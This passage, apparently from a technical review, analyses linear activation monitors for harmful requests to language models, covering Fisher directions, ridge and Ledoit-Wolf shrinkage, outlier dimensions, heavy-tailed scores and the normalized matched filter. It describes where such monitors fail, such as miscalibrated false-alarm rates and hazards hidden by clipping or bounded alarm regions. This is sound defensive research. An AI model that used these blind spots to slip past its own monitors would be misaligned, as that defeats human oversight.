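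One workaround is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and gives the remaining directions zero weight. Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*, show that the worst-case error rate of Fisher's rule with a pseudo-inverse tends to 50%, the same as guessing, as $p/n$ grows without limit, even if $n$ also grows. The worst case is taken over all pairs of Gaussian classes that are at least a given distance apart and whose covariance eigenvalues lie between fixed limits.

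Their proof uses a round cloud. The training deviations then span a random subspace of about $n$ dimensions, which contains only about $n/p$ of the squared mean difference. The pseudo-inverse discards everything outside this subspace, so the sensitivity is at most about $\Delta\sqrt{n/p}$. With $\Delta = 3.16$, 4,096 coordinates and 400 examples, $d'$ is at most about 1. If the means were known, projecting onto their difference would give a $d'$ of 3.16.

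Errors in the estimated means can make Fisher's rule fail even when the covariance is known exactly. In *Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis by Thresholding for High Dimensional Data*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2011) prove that these errors alone can drive the rule's performance to chance if $p/n$ grows without limit while $\Delta$ stays bounded. They also prove that Fisher's rule approaches the best possible error rate when $p$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. That condition is stricter than necessary in the Gaussian case, where Wang and Jiang's formula suggests that the loss disappears whenever $p/n$ tends to zero.

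### Ignoring the correlations

The simplest remedy is to estimate only the variances and set all the covariances to zero. Each weight is then the mean difference on that coordinate divided by the coordinate's variance. Statisticians call this the independence rule or naive Bayes. It requires estimating 4,096 variances instead of 8.4 million matrix entries, and a few hundred examples are usually enough to estimate each variance to within about 10%.

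In the example with one noisy coordinate, the true covariance is diagonal, so this rule recovers the Fisher direction. In the earlier cloud, both coordinates have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. Because the variances are equal, the rule gives the same direction as the mean difference, with a $d'$ of 1.34 instead of the Fisher direction's 2.24.

Bickel and Levina show that the earlier bound for the plain mean difference also applies to the diagonal rule, except that $K$ is now the condition number of the correlation matrix rather than the covariance matrix. Unequal variances therefore no longer weaken the bound. For gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, Bickel and Levina estimate $K$ at roughly 30, which guarantees the diagonal rule about 35% of the best sensitivity. The diagonal rule did much better than Fisher's rule on those data.

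However, even weak correlations can make $K$ very large if many coordinates share them. If every pair of 4,096 coordinates had a correlation of 0.1, $K$ would be 456 and the guarantee would fall to 9%. Bickel and Levina's guarantee for estimated parameters also assumes that the later coordinates of the class means become small in a known order, which makes the means easy to estimate, but the coordinates of an activation have no such natural order.

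A designer could also keep only some of the coordinates and estimate their full covariance. In an example by Fan and colleagues with correlated measurements, Fisher's rule on 10 or 20 measurements outperformed the diagonal rule on all of them. Sparse discriminants select the coordinates automatically. They work well if only a few entries of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ are nonzero, but we have no general reason to expect that in the residual stream, where a model may spread a feature over thousands of coordinates.

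### Ridge regularization

Ridge regularization, which Sadeghi and Becker used in the formula $(\hat\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, keeps the correlations but limits the error caused by very small eigenvalues. Along a sample eigenvector with eigenvalue $l$, it divides the mean difference by $l+\lambda$ instead of $l$. If $\lambda$ is 1, an eigenvalue of 100 hardly changes, while one of 0.002 becomes 1.002 and no longer produces an enormous weight. As $\lambda$ grows, the differences between the eigenvalues matter less, so the direction turns from Fisher's toward the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker also varied $\lambda$ in this way to compare directions for monitoring a model with directions for steering its behaviour.

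With a known covariance, the ridge can only hurt. In the example with one noisy coordinate, it would have the following effect:

| $\lambda$ | $d'$ | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Fisher direction) | 3.16 | 80% |
| 1 | 3.05 | 77% |
| 10 | 1.82 | 31% |
| 100 | 1.18 | 13% |
| Infinite (mean difference) | 1.09 | 11% |

With an estimated covariance, the ridge can help a great deal. Zhang, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis*, give an approximation for its error rate. Applying their formulas to the 4,096-dimensional example, again with known means, gives:

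| Examples | Hit rate without regularization | Hit rate with $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 46% | 70% |
| 4,500 | 8% | 66% |
| 1,000 | No inverse exists | 45% |

A thousand examples with a ridge are almost as good as 8,192 without one.

When $n$ is below $p$, a ridge with $\lambda$ close to zero gives by far the largest weights to directions with zero sample variance, whereas the pseudo-inverse gives them zero weight. With 1,000 examples, 4,096 coordinates and equal true variance in every direction, these directions contain about three quarters of the squared mean difference. If the means were known, a monitor with a vanishing ridge would keep about 87% of the best possible sensitivity, compared with at most 49% for the pseudo-inverse.

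### When the evidence lies in quiet directions

The ridge works well in the example because most of the evidence lies in a direction of ordinary variance. If the second coordinate instead has variance 0.01 and the hazard shifts it by 0.3, the shift is still three standard deviations, so $\Delta$ is still 3.16. With 8,192 examples, the hit rate is still 46% without regularization, but only about 10% with $\lambda = 1$. The ridge inflates the variance estimate for the second coordinate more than 100-fold, so the monitor barely uses the best evidence available.

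Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the mean difference lies along a single eigenvector of the true covariance, the ridge discriminant becomes less accurate as that eigenvector's variance decreases, even when $\Delta$ stays the same. The accuracy of the unregularized Fisher rule depends only on $\Delta$ and the numbers of examples. In a simulation with 100 coordinates and 100 examples per class, they held the best possible error rate at 10% and placed the mean difference along the eigenvector with the largest, a middle or the smallest eigenvalue. The ridge discriminant did worst when the difference lay along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. Multiplying that eigenvalue by 20 before training largely fixed the problem. They built on this with a method that adjusts unusually large or small eigenvalues.

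How often a mean difference falls in low-variance directions has to be measured. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, analyse an average case, in which the coordinates of the class means are independent random numbers with the same distribution. No direction then tends to have a larger shift than any other, so the evidence per direction is strongest where the variance is lowest. Even in this average case, the condition number doesn't determine how well the ridge works, and a designer would need to know the whole spectrum to predict the result. They compare two families of covariance matrices with similar condition numbers, scaling the class means so that the best possible error rate is 1% in both. In one family, the eigenvalues follow an exponential distribution, and in the other they come from a model of how populations branch over time. The ridge discriminant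 makes far more errors with the exponential eigenvalues.

### Letting the data set the amount of shrinkage

The right $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the activations and the number of examples. A designer can try several values on held-out examples or use the formula of Ledoit and Wolf, which needs no held-out data. They take a weighted average of the sample covariance and a perfectly round one,

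$$\hat\Sigma_b = (1-b)\hat\Sigma + b\,vI,$$

where $v$ is the average sample variance and $b$ is a number between 0 and 1, called the shrinkage intensity. Every eigenvalue moves a fraction $b$ of the way toward the average. Since the length of the weight vector is irrelevant, this gives the same direction as a ridge with

$$\lambda = \frac{b\,v}{1-b}.$$

Linear Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage automatically chooses a point on the ridge path. The best shrinkage intensity is the expected squared error of the sample covariance divided by its expected squared distance from the scaled identity target. This ratio is close to zero when the sample covariance is accurate, and close to one when most of its distance from the target is sampling error. Ledoit and Wolf estimate the ratio from the data without assuming Gaussian activations, and their simulations suggest the method works with as few as 20 examples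 and 20 variables.

The formula minimizes the squared error of the covariance matrix, whereas a monitor needs a good direction. The squared error depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, but the direction is computed from the inverse, which depends mostly on the small ones. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 8,192 examples, the best intensity by this criterion is about 0.18, equivalent to a $\lambda$ of 0.22. The hit rate is then 64%, well above the 46% without shrinkage but below the 70% for $\lambda = 1$. The difference is due to the one noisy coordinate, which makes the true covariance look far from round. The formula therefore shrinks all the eigenvalues less, including the 4,095 whose true values are equal. *A Direct Approach to Sparse Discriminant Analysis in Ultra-high Dimensions* warns that even a better estimate of the inverse covariance does not necessarily improve the classifier.

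Nonlinear shrinkage, a later extension, keeps the eigenvectors of the sample covariance and separately replaces each eigenvalue with an estimate of the true variance along its eigenvector. In the example, it would move the eigenvalues between 0.09 and 2.9 back to about 1 and leave the large one near 100, which almost restores the true covariance. It can't do as well when the true variances differ and the sample eigenvectors mix low-variance directions with higher-variance ones. Neither the linear nor the nonlinear formula uses the mean difference, so each gives the same shrinkage whether the evidence lies in high-variance or low-variance directions.

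### Keeping only the leading components

Another common approach is to use principal component analysis to find the $k$ directions of largest sample variance, then apply Fisher's rule within them. Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues (2020), in *Asymptotic Analysis of an Ensemble of Randomly Projected Linear Discriminants*, note that this approach is popular in face recognition. Because $k$ replaces $p$ in Wang and Jiang's formula, estimating the covariance of 100 components from 1,000 examples reduces sensitivity by only about 5%.

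As with the 15 directions that Rachmil and colleagues kept, keeping only the top components assumes that the hazard shifts the activations along directions in which they already vary a lot. In the example, the noisy coordinate is the first component. The quiet coordinate with the strong evidence varies about as much as thousands of others, so the top 100 components retain very little of it. The best possible $d'$ within them is about 1.1, hardly more than that of the noisy coordinate alone. A ridge also reduces the influence of quiet directions, but gradually and without setting their weights to zero.

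Niyazi and colleagues study a method that projects the data onto a random subspace, fits Fisher's rule there and averages the scores over many subspaces. The average does much better than a single random projection, which usually does poorly. They prove that, in the limit of large $n$ and $p$, the averaged rule is equivalent to a ridge whose strength depends on the dimension of the subspaces. It therefore can't outperform a ridge with a well-chosen $\lambda$.

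### Counting tokens as examples

The formulas above assume independent examples, so they may not hold if a designer makes up for a shortage of data by using every token as a separate example. Tokens from the same conversation share a subject, a language and a style, so their activations are correlated. A hundred conversations of 500 tokens each provide 50,000 activations, more than 12 times the number of coordinates, but fewer than 50,000 independent examples.

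Suppose any two tokens in a conversation have a correlation of 0.1 along some direction. For estimating the mean along it, $N$ activations from conversations of $m$ tokens are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\times 0.1}$$

independent ones, which is about 980 here. For estimating a Gaussian variance, the squared correlation of 0.01 takes the place of 0.1, and the 50,000 activations are worth about 8,300. If that held in every direction, the hit rate in the example with known means would be roughly 47%, not the 76% that a designer would expect from 50,000 independent examples. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 50,000 activations to about 400 for the variance.

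Tokens from the same conversation are probably most correlated in directions that represent something constant throughout it, such as its topic. A hazard might also differ from benign use in these directions. Ledoit and Wolf's formula also assumes independent examples, so it will tend to shrink too little if the designer treats each token as an independent example. Collecting more conversations helps more than collecting more tokens from the same ones, and held-out data should consist of whole conversations.

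### Tests on language models

Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, compare several of these remedies on harmful prompts. Their monitor, HERALD, computes a Fisher direction at every layer of a language model and projects the activation at the prompt's last token onto it. It then summarizes how the score changes from layer to layer in seven numbers, such as its final value and its average, and a small neural network classifies the prompt from these. The table shows average F1 scores, in percent, for different choices of direction:

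| Direction at each layer | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, no regularization | 61.3 | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| Random | 77.2 | 76.9 | 79.9 |
| Fisher, diagonal covariance | 85.2 | 84.9 | 88.2 |
| Mean difference | 85.8 | 85.5 | 88.5 |
| Fisher, ridge with $\lambda = 0.01$ | 86.0 | 85.9 | 89.0 |
| Fisher, Ledoit-Wolf | 86.3 | 86.3 | 89.3 |

Without regularization, the Fisher directions were worse than random ones. The diagonal correction was slightly worse than no correction, so the correlations between coordinates seem to matter.

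The size of the collapse is hard to explain with the $p/n$ formula. Mohammad and Bayazıt attribute it to having far fewer examples than dimensions, but their full training set contains more than 10,000 prompts, and the activations of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 coordinates. At that ratio, the formula predicts that the Fisher direction would keep at least three quarters of its sensitivity. The cause could be near-duplicate prompts, which would make the effective number of examples much smaller, or eigenvalues so close to zero that rounding errors make the computed inverse inaccurate.

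With only 100 training examples, the F1 score was 52.1 without regularization, 78.3 with a diagonal covariance, 79.6 with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage and 81.7 with the fixed ridge. The fixed ridge scored highest, although Mohammad and Bayazıt describe Ledoit-Wolf as especially helpful when data are scarce.

Correcting for covariance raised the mean difference's score by only 0.5 to 0.8 points, far less than the gains Sadeghi and Becker found for single probes. HERALD's neural network may hide part of the benefit, because it combines information from all the layers and scores almost 80 even with random directions. On the last layer alone, the Ledoit-Wolf direction scored 0.2 to 1.9 points higher than logistic regression across the four models tested.

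Mohammad and Bayazıt also report that training on different random 80% samples of the data hardly changes the directions, with cosine similarities above 0.97. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, since two such samples share about 80% of their examples.

Qu (2026), in *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, tests much smaller training sets, with 2 to 10 examples per class. The tasks are ordinary text classification, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types, and the inputs are embeddings, vectors that a model produces to represent a whole text. Qu examines a family of discriminants that use a pseudo-inverse, which removes exactly the subspace containing all the differences between the classes when every class has the same number of examples. Qu confirmed this on embeddings and on residual-stream activations. In the most extreme case, only rounding error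 remained, and running the same computation with a different number of processor threads changed the accuracy by up to 57 percentage points. Replacing the pseudo-inverse with a ridge outperformed the best of the original methods in 45 of 48 settings.

Qu also compares Fisher's rule with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage against two standard methods. One is a logistic regression with a tuned penalty. The other is the nearest-centroid rule, which assigns a text to the class with the closest mean and is equivalent to using the plain mean difference when there are two classes. The table shows accuracy on the banking questions with five examples per class, or 385 in total:

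| Embedding model | Coordinates | Nearest centroid | Logistic regression | Fisher, Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 1,024 | 84.6% | 85.4% | 82.1% |
| E5-Mistral | 4,096 | 60.2% | 72.0% | 76.0% |

With E5-Mistral embeddings, the shrunken Fisher rule was more accurate than nearest centroid and logistic regression in all 16 combinations of four datasets and four training-set sizes, by an average of 7.1 and 3.1 percentage points respectively. With BGE-large, it was less accurate than nearest centroid in all 16. The number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference. After Qu reduced the E5-Mistral embeddings to 1,024 dimensions, the shrunken Fisher rule still had an accuracy of 75.4% on the banking questions, compared with 63.3% for nearest centroid.

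E5-Mistral is the closer parallel to an activation monitor because its developers adapted it from a language model that generates text, whereas BGE-large is a bidirectional encoder, which reads a whole text at once. But E5-Mistral is the only such model in the comparison, and Qu did not measure the shape of its embedding distribution. Qu suggests that whitening may help other models if logistic regression far outperforms nearest centroid in a quick pilot run, but did not test this as a rule.

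## Outlier dimensions and heavy tails in activations

A few of the numbers in a language model's activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. The coordinates with these huge values are called outlier dimensions, and the values often appear only at particular tokens, such as the first. Outlier dimensions are easy to confuse with heavy tails, which have more effect on false alarms. Heavy tails mean that, among examples of one class, extreme scores occur more often than in a Gaussian distribution with the same variance. Either property can occur without the other, and they call for different remedies.

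### Where the outlier dimensions are

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues reported activations up to 100,000 times larger than others. By their definition, as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) restates it, a model has massive activations if its largest value exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median magnitude. In LLaMA2-7B they found such values in only two of the 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025), An, Zhao and colleagues found the same two coordinates in the same model.

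Raman, Sharma and Zhang (2025), in *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models*, measured the largest values in the early layers of five models, averaging over 100 samples of text. All of them were at the first token:

| Model | Largest value (coordinate) | Second largest (coordinate) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −328 (588) | −303 (1016) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −301 (788) | −275 (1384) |
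| Llama-2-13B | −1,211 (4743) | −708 (2100) |
| GPT-2 | −450 (1591) | −389 (506) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −9,057 (458) | −5,757 (2570) |

The outliers persist through most of the network. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that the second of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers adds them to the residual stream and layer 31 cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear at layer 7 and disappear in the last two. The activations that middle-layer probes read therefore contain the outliers at full size.

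*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the trigger for massive activations in Llama-3.2-1B to one coordinate of the input to the second layer's feed-forward network. In one example, that coordinate was 8.8 at the first token, while all the others were below 2 in magnitude. The network's output then contained massive values, which can reach about 400 in this model. The inputs were random tokens with no start token, so the effect did not require meaningful text or a special marker. Mao and colleagues found a similar trigger in all six models they examined, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters.

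The position of the outliers depends on the model. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B has massive activations at the first full stop rather than the first token, unless the text begins with the special start token, where they then occur instead. Position may also explain why Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. They recorded activations at words in ordinary sentences. Qwen2.5 adds no start token by default, so the opening word of a sentence is in the first position, which Llama 3 fills with a start token. Li and Subramani did not test this explanation.

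Skipping the first token does not always remove every outlier. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained a GPT-2-style model with 1.4 billion parameters. Its largest values averaged about 57,000 at the first token and still about 7,000 at later ones.

### What they do to a monitor

Massive activations hardly depend on the text. *A Refined Analysis* reports that replacing them with their average over many inputs did little harm to the model, although setting them to zero severely degraded it. At a fixed start token, the activation is the same for every request because the model processes text from left to right, so later tokens cannot affect it.

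A constant activation cannot help a monitor detect anything, but it can harm a monitor that averages over tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token contributes −301/$n$ to coordinate 788 of the average over $n$ tokens, which is about −30 for a ten-token request and −0.3 for a thousand-token request. This coordinate of the average may then depend on little except the length of the request.

The constant also distorts the covariance if the designer treats tokens as separate examples. If one token in 500 is a first token, a value of −9,057 there and values near zero elsewhere give the coordinate a variance of about 160,000, even though no two requests differ in it. This variance can make automatic shrinkage regularize too little, although it would be harmless if the designer knew the covariance, because the Fisher direction would give the coordinate a tiny weight. In the earlier example with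 4,096 coordinates and 8,192 examples, Ledoit and Wolf's formula gave a ridge of 0.22 when the noisy coordinate had a variance of 100. With a variance of 160,000, it would give about 0.01, which is almost no regularization.

Outlier dimensions also make activations strongly anisotropic, meaning that the variance differs greatly between directions. Li and Subramani found that one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of the models with large outliers. In the other models, explaining that much variance took hundreds of components. A designer who keeps only the leading components may therefore keep little besides the outliers.

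Future models may not have these outliers. Kaul and colleagues almost eliminated them by changing the optimizer and the attention formula, without making the model worse at predicting text. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, Vemula (2026) split the residual stream of small models into a scratchpad and a protected channel for the answer, but a smaller outlier still formed at the start token inside the protected channel.

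### Kurtosis over coordinates and over examples

Kurtosis, a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a Gaussian. Kaul and colleagues report a kurtosis of 1,657 at the first token and 352 at other tokens, averaged over layers, for their 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Kaul and colleagues average over the coordinates of a single activation, so their figures are not evidence that monitor scores have heavy tails. A monitor's false-alarm rate depends on how one score varies over many benign requests. Suppose every benign activation has 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and the first coordinate has a mean of 1,000 while the others have a mean of 0. The kurtosis over the coordinates of any one activation is about 4,000, yet every linear score is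 exactly Gaussian over requests. Now suppose instead that all the coordinates have mean 0, and that each request multiplies all of them by its own random factor, which is occasionally very large. The coordinates of any one activation look Gaussian, with a kurtosis near 3, but the scores have heavy tails over requests.

Changing the axes can also change the kurtosis over coordinates without affecting a monitor's scores. Kaul and colleagues show that a suitable rotation reduces this kurtosis to 3 by spreading a single outlier evenly over all coordinates.

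Vemula reports an excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) of 81 for a standard 160-million-parameter model on a batch of ordinary web text. None of these studies separates benign from hazardous activations or reports how a projected score varies within a class. They show that many models have outlier dimensions, but not how heavy the tails of a monitor's scores are. A designer can check this by scoring held-out benign requests. If the scores are Gaussian, about one in 1,000 should be more than 3.09 standard deviations above the mean.

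### The Fisher direction under heavy tails

Elliptical distributions make it possible to change the tails while keeping the shape of the cloud. Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions*, defines them by

$$x = \mu + \xi A u,$$

where $u$ is a random direction, uniform on the unit sphere, and $\xi$ is a random length that is independent of it. The matrix $A$ stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. The scatter matrix $S = AA^\top$ describes the shape of the cloud, and the distribution of $\xi$ determines the tails. If the covariance exists, it is a multiple of $S$.

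The standard heavy-tailed example is the multivariate t distribution. A sample from it has the form $\sqrt{\nu/V}\,g$, where $g$ is a Gaussian vector with covariance $S$ and $V$ is the sum of the squares of $\nu$ independent standard Gaussian variables, drawn independently of $g$. The tails are heavy when $\nu$, called the degrees of freedom, is small, and the distribution is almost Gaussian when $\nu$ is very large. For $\nu$ above 2, the covariance is $\nu/(\nu-2)$ times $S$.

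Suppose the benign and hazardous classes have the same elliptical distribution except for a shift of $\delta$. The Fisher direction is then still the best linear direction at every false-alarm rate. Feng shows that any weighted sum of the coordinates is again elliptical, with scale $\sqrt{w^\top S w}$, and the shape of its tails is the same for every $w$. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of the standardized score, and $q$ the value it exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The hit rate is

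$$1 - F\left(q - \frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top S w}}\right).$$

Only the fraction depends on $w$, and increasing it never lowers the hit rate. Maximizing the fraction is Fisher's problem with $S$ in place of $\Sigma$. Since $S$ is proportional to $\Sigma$, the best direction is the same as Fisher's.

### Thresholds and hit rates

The right threshold does change. For a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the probability of a score more than $k$ standard deviations above the mean is

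$$\frac1\pi\left(\arctan\frac1k - \frac{k}{1+k^2}\right).$$

The table shows what happens when an operator knows the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores but wrongly assumes that the scores are Gaussian:

| Intended false-alarm rate | Threshold in standard deviations | Actual rate, 3 degrees of freedom | Actual rate, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 5.7% | 7.9% |
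| 1% | 2.33 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.64% | 0.52% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.38% | 0.24% |

When the target false-alarm rate is 10%, the monitor raises fewer false alarms than intended. When the target is 0.1% and the scores follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, it raises 6,400 per million benign requests instead of 1,000. Passing a check at 1% is therefore weak evidence that the monitor will meet stricter targets.

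An operator can avoid this error by setting the threshold from held-out benign scores, without assuming a distribution. If the scores follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the correct threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate is 5.9 standard deviations above the benign mean. At the sensitivity of 3.16 used in earlier examples, lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% then reduces the hit rate from 79% to 0.9%. With Gaussian scores, the same change reduces it from 80% to 53%.

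### A bounded alarm region

A nonlinear detector can do better, because the likelihood ratio is no longer linear. For two t distributions with the same scatter matrix,

$$\Lambda(x) = \left(\frac{\nu + d_0^2}{\nu + d_1^2}\right)^{(\nu+p)/2}, \qquad d_c^2 = (x-\mu_c)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu_c).$$

Far from both means, $d_0$ and $d_1$ are almost equal, so the ratio approaches 1 and a very extreme activation provides almost no evidence about which class it came from. In the Gaussian case, by contrast, the evidence grows without limit as the activation moves in the Fisher direction.

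By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best detector raises an alarm when $\Lambda(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\eta$, which means that

$$\nu + d_0^2 > c\,(\nu + d_1^2), \qquad c = \eta^{2/(\nu+p)}.$$

When $\eta$ is 1, the condition reduces to $d_0 > d_1$, and the boundary is flat and halfway between the means. When $\eta$ is above 1, $c$ is too, and the inequality fails far from the means in every direction, so the alarm region is a bounded ellipsoid near the hazardous mean. With three degrees of freedom and a sensitivity of 3.16, the region is bounded at every false-alarm rate below 3.6%. Feng gives a linear rule for elliptical classes with a constant that depends on the base rate, but for t distributions the rule is exactly optimal only when $\eta$ is 1.

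In one dimension, the ellipsoid is an interval. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the best detector flags only scores between about 3.3 and 3.6 standard deviations above the benign mean. It catches 14% of hazards, compared with 0.9% for an ordinary threshold. A score of 3.45 standard deviations is 142 times as probable under the hazard as under benign use, whereas a score of 10 is only 4.5 times as probable. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the interval is much wider, and the best detector catches only slightly more hazards than the threshold, 82% instead of 79%.

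However, the interval is optimal only for the assumed shift. If a hazard moved the activations twice as far, most of its scores would fall above the upper limit and go undetected. An operator who does not know how strong the hazard will be therefore has good reason to flag very high scores too.

### Extremes in the sample covariance

Heavy tails also make the Fisher direction harder to estimate. The sample covariance averages squared deviations, so a single extreme example can change it a lot. Suppose the true variance along some direction is 1 and the sample has 1,000 ordinary examples. Adding one activation 30 standard deviations from the mean raises the estimated variance to about 1.9, which roughly halves that direction's weight.

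For $n$ independent examples, the squared standard error of an estimated variance $\sigma^2$ is roughly

$$\frac{(\kappa-1)\sigma^4}{n},$$

where $\kappa$ is the kurtosis over examples. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, and a t distribution with five degrees of freedom has a kurtosis of 9, so the latter needs four times as many examples for the same accuracy. With four degrees of freedom or fewer, the kurtosis is infinite and the error shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$.

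One remedy is to use each example's direction from the class centre and ignore its distance. The designer subtracts the centre from each example, divides each deviation by its length and averages the outer products. Feng calls the result the spatial sign covariance matrix. Feng uses the spatial median as the centre, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the examples. Extreme values affect it much less than they affect the mean. A related method, the multivariate Kendall's tau matrix, uses the directions between pairs of examples, so it needs no centre.

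Under an elliptical distribution, both matrices have the same eigenvectors as the true scatter matrix, however heavy the tails, but their eigenvalues are different. In the earlier two-coordinate example with variances of 100 and 1, the eigenvalues of the sign covariance are in the ratio 10 to 1. Applying its inverse to a mean difference of (10, 3) gives weights proportional to (1, 3), with a $d'$ of 1.82 instead of 3.16. In high dimensions this distortion becomes small if no direction has a much larger variance than the rest, but outlier dimensions can violate that condition.

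Tyler's estimator corrects the eigenvalues too. If $y_i$ is the deviation of example $i$ from the centre, the estimate $\hat V$ solves

$$\hat V = \frac pn\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{y_i y_i^\top}{y_i^\top \hat V^{-1}y_i}.$$

The designer starts with any positive definite matrix, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, rescales the result and repeats until it stops changing. Each example's contribution is divided by its squared whitened length, so an activation that is 30 times too long counts no more than any other. The equation determines the scatter matrix only up to scale, which is enough to find the Fisher direction. If the activations are Gaussian, the method loses little accuracy in high dimensions, because the whitened lengths, and therefore the weights, are nearly equal.

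Tyler's estimator needs more examples than coordinates. According to Feng, a solution exists if every subspace of dimension $k$ contains less than a fraction $k/p$ of the examples, where $p$ is the number of coordinates. With 1,000 examples and 4,096 coordinates, all the examples lie in a subspace of at most 1,000 dimensions, which violates the condition. A designer can then add a multiple of the identity matrix at each step, as in ridge regularization, but has to choose the multiple. Even with enough examples, robust estimation does not remove the sampling error that depends on $p/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples.

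### Dropping tokens and clipping values

The simplest remedy for massive activations at the first token is to leave that token out. This loses no information when the first token is always the same start token. Otherwise, the designer has to locate the model's outliers first. In Mistral-7B without a start token, for example, dropping the first token would remove a word of the request and keep the outlier.

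Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Zschetzsche, Weimar and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of weak signals under arbitrary noise distributions*, explain why something similar is optimal when a detector combines many noisy measurements of a weak signal. Each measurement should pass through a function proportional to the rate at which its log-likelihood changes with the strength of the signal. For independent t-distributed measurements of scale 1, the function is

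$$\frac{(\nu+1)x}{\nu+x^2}.$$

With three degrees of freedom, it rises until $x$ is one standard deviation from the mean and then falls. A value six standard deviations out counts about a third as much as a value one standard deviation out. Clipping is a rough approximation, since it caps large values but doesn't reduce their contribution as they grow. Zschetzsche and colleagues warn that discarding outliers loses information about the signal.

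In a test on data from magnetic sensors, where the noise included geomagnetic spikes, a small neural network learned the function from noise alone. The resulting detector clearly outperformed standard ones. Training on noise alone is similar to fitting a monitor on only benign traffic, although a hazard may change activations in more ways than by adding a weak signal.

A monitor has to clip activations before it adds up coordinates or tokens, because clipping only the final score changes no alarms unless the limit is at or below the threshold. It should also clip only its own copy of the activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that clamping three massive coordinates inside GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models made all three models worse at predicting text, although the test used only eight sequences. Even on a copy, clipping hides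 any hazard that shows up mainly as very large values.

### Normalizing length and the matched filter

In a multivariate t distribution, one random factor multiplies all of an activation's coordinates, and extreme activations occur when this factor is large. Dividing each activation by its length would remove the factor. Many language models do something similar when they normalize the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward block.

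Raw length is a poor estimate of the common factor if a few outlier dimensions account for most of it. It is better to subtract the benign mean and whiten first, so that all directions contribute equally. Projecting the whitened, length-normalized activation onto the whitened mean difference then gives

$$\cos\theta = \frac{\delta^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu_0)}{\sqrt{\delta^\top S^{-1}\delta}\,\sqrt{(x-\mu_0)^\top S^{-1}(x-\mu_0)}}.$$

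Radar engineers call this the normalized matched filter and use it to find targets in clutter, the unwanted echoes from land or sea, whose strength can vary greatly from place to place. The numerator is the Fisher score. Dividing it by the whitened length makes the result independent of the clutter's strength, so the false-alarm rate stays the same when that strength changes.

With 4,096 coordinates, $\cos\theta$ is very nearly Gaussian for benign activations, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/64. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires a threshold of 3.09/64, or about 0.048. If the designer knows the means and the scatter matrix, the hit rates at a sensitivity of 3.16 are:

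| Distribution | Detector | Hit rate at 1% false alarms | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Fisher score | 80% | 53% |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | Fisher score | 79% | 0.9% |
| t, 3 degrees of freedom | Normalized matched filter | 88% | 79% |

The filter does better here than the Fisher score does on Gaussian data with the same covariance. A few very long activations account for much of the variance of the t distribution, and most of the others lie closer to their mean than the covariance suggests. Once the monitor can estimate each activation's factor, it can easily detect the hazard's shift in most of them. The likelihood ratio would catch slightly more, about 82% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, but it requires knowing the shift's size as well as its direction.

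The filter takes more computation than a linear monitor because it has to compute the whitened length. For 4,096 coordinates, that takes up to about 17 million multiplications per activation, or roughly 0.2% of the computation of a model with 8 billion parameters. The filter also discards any evidence in the length.

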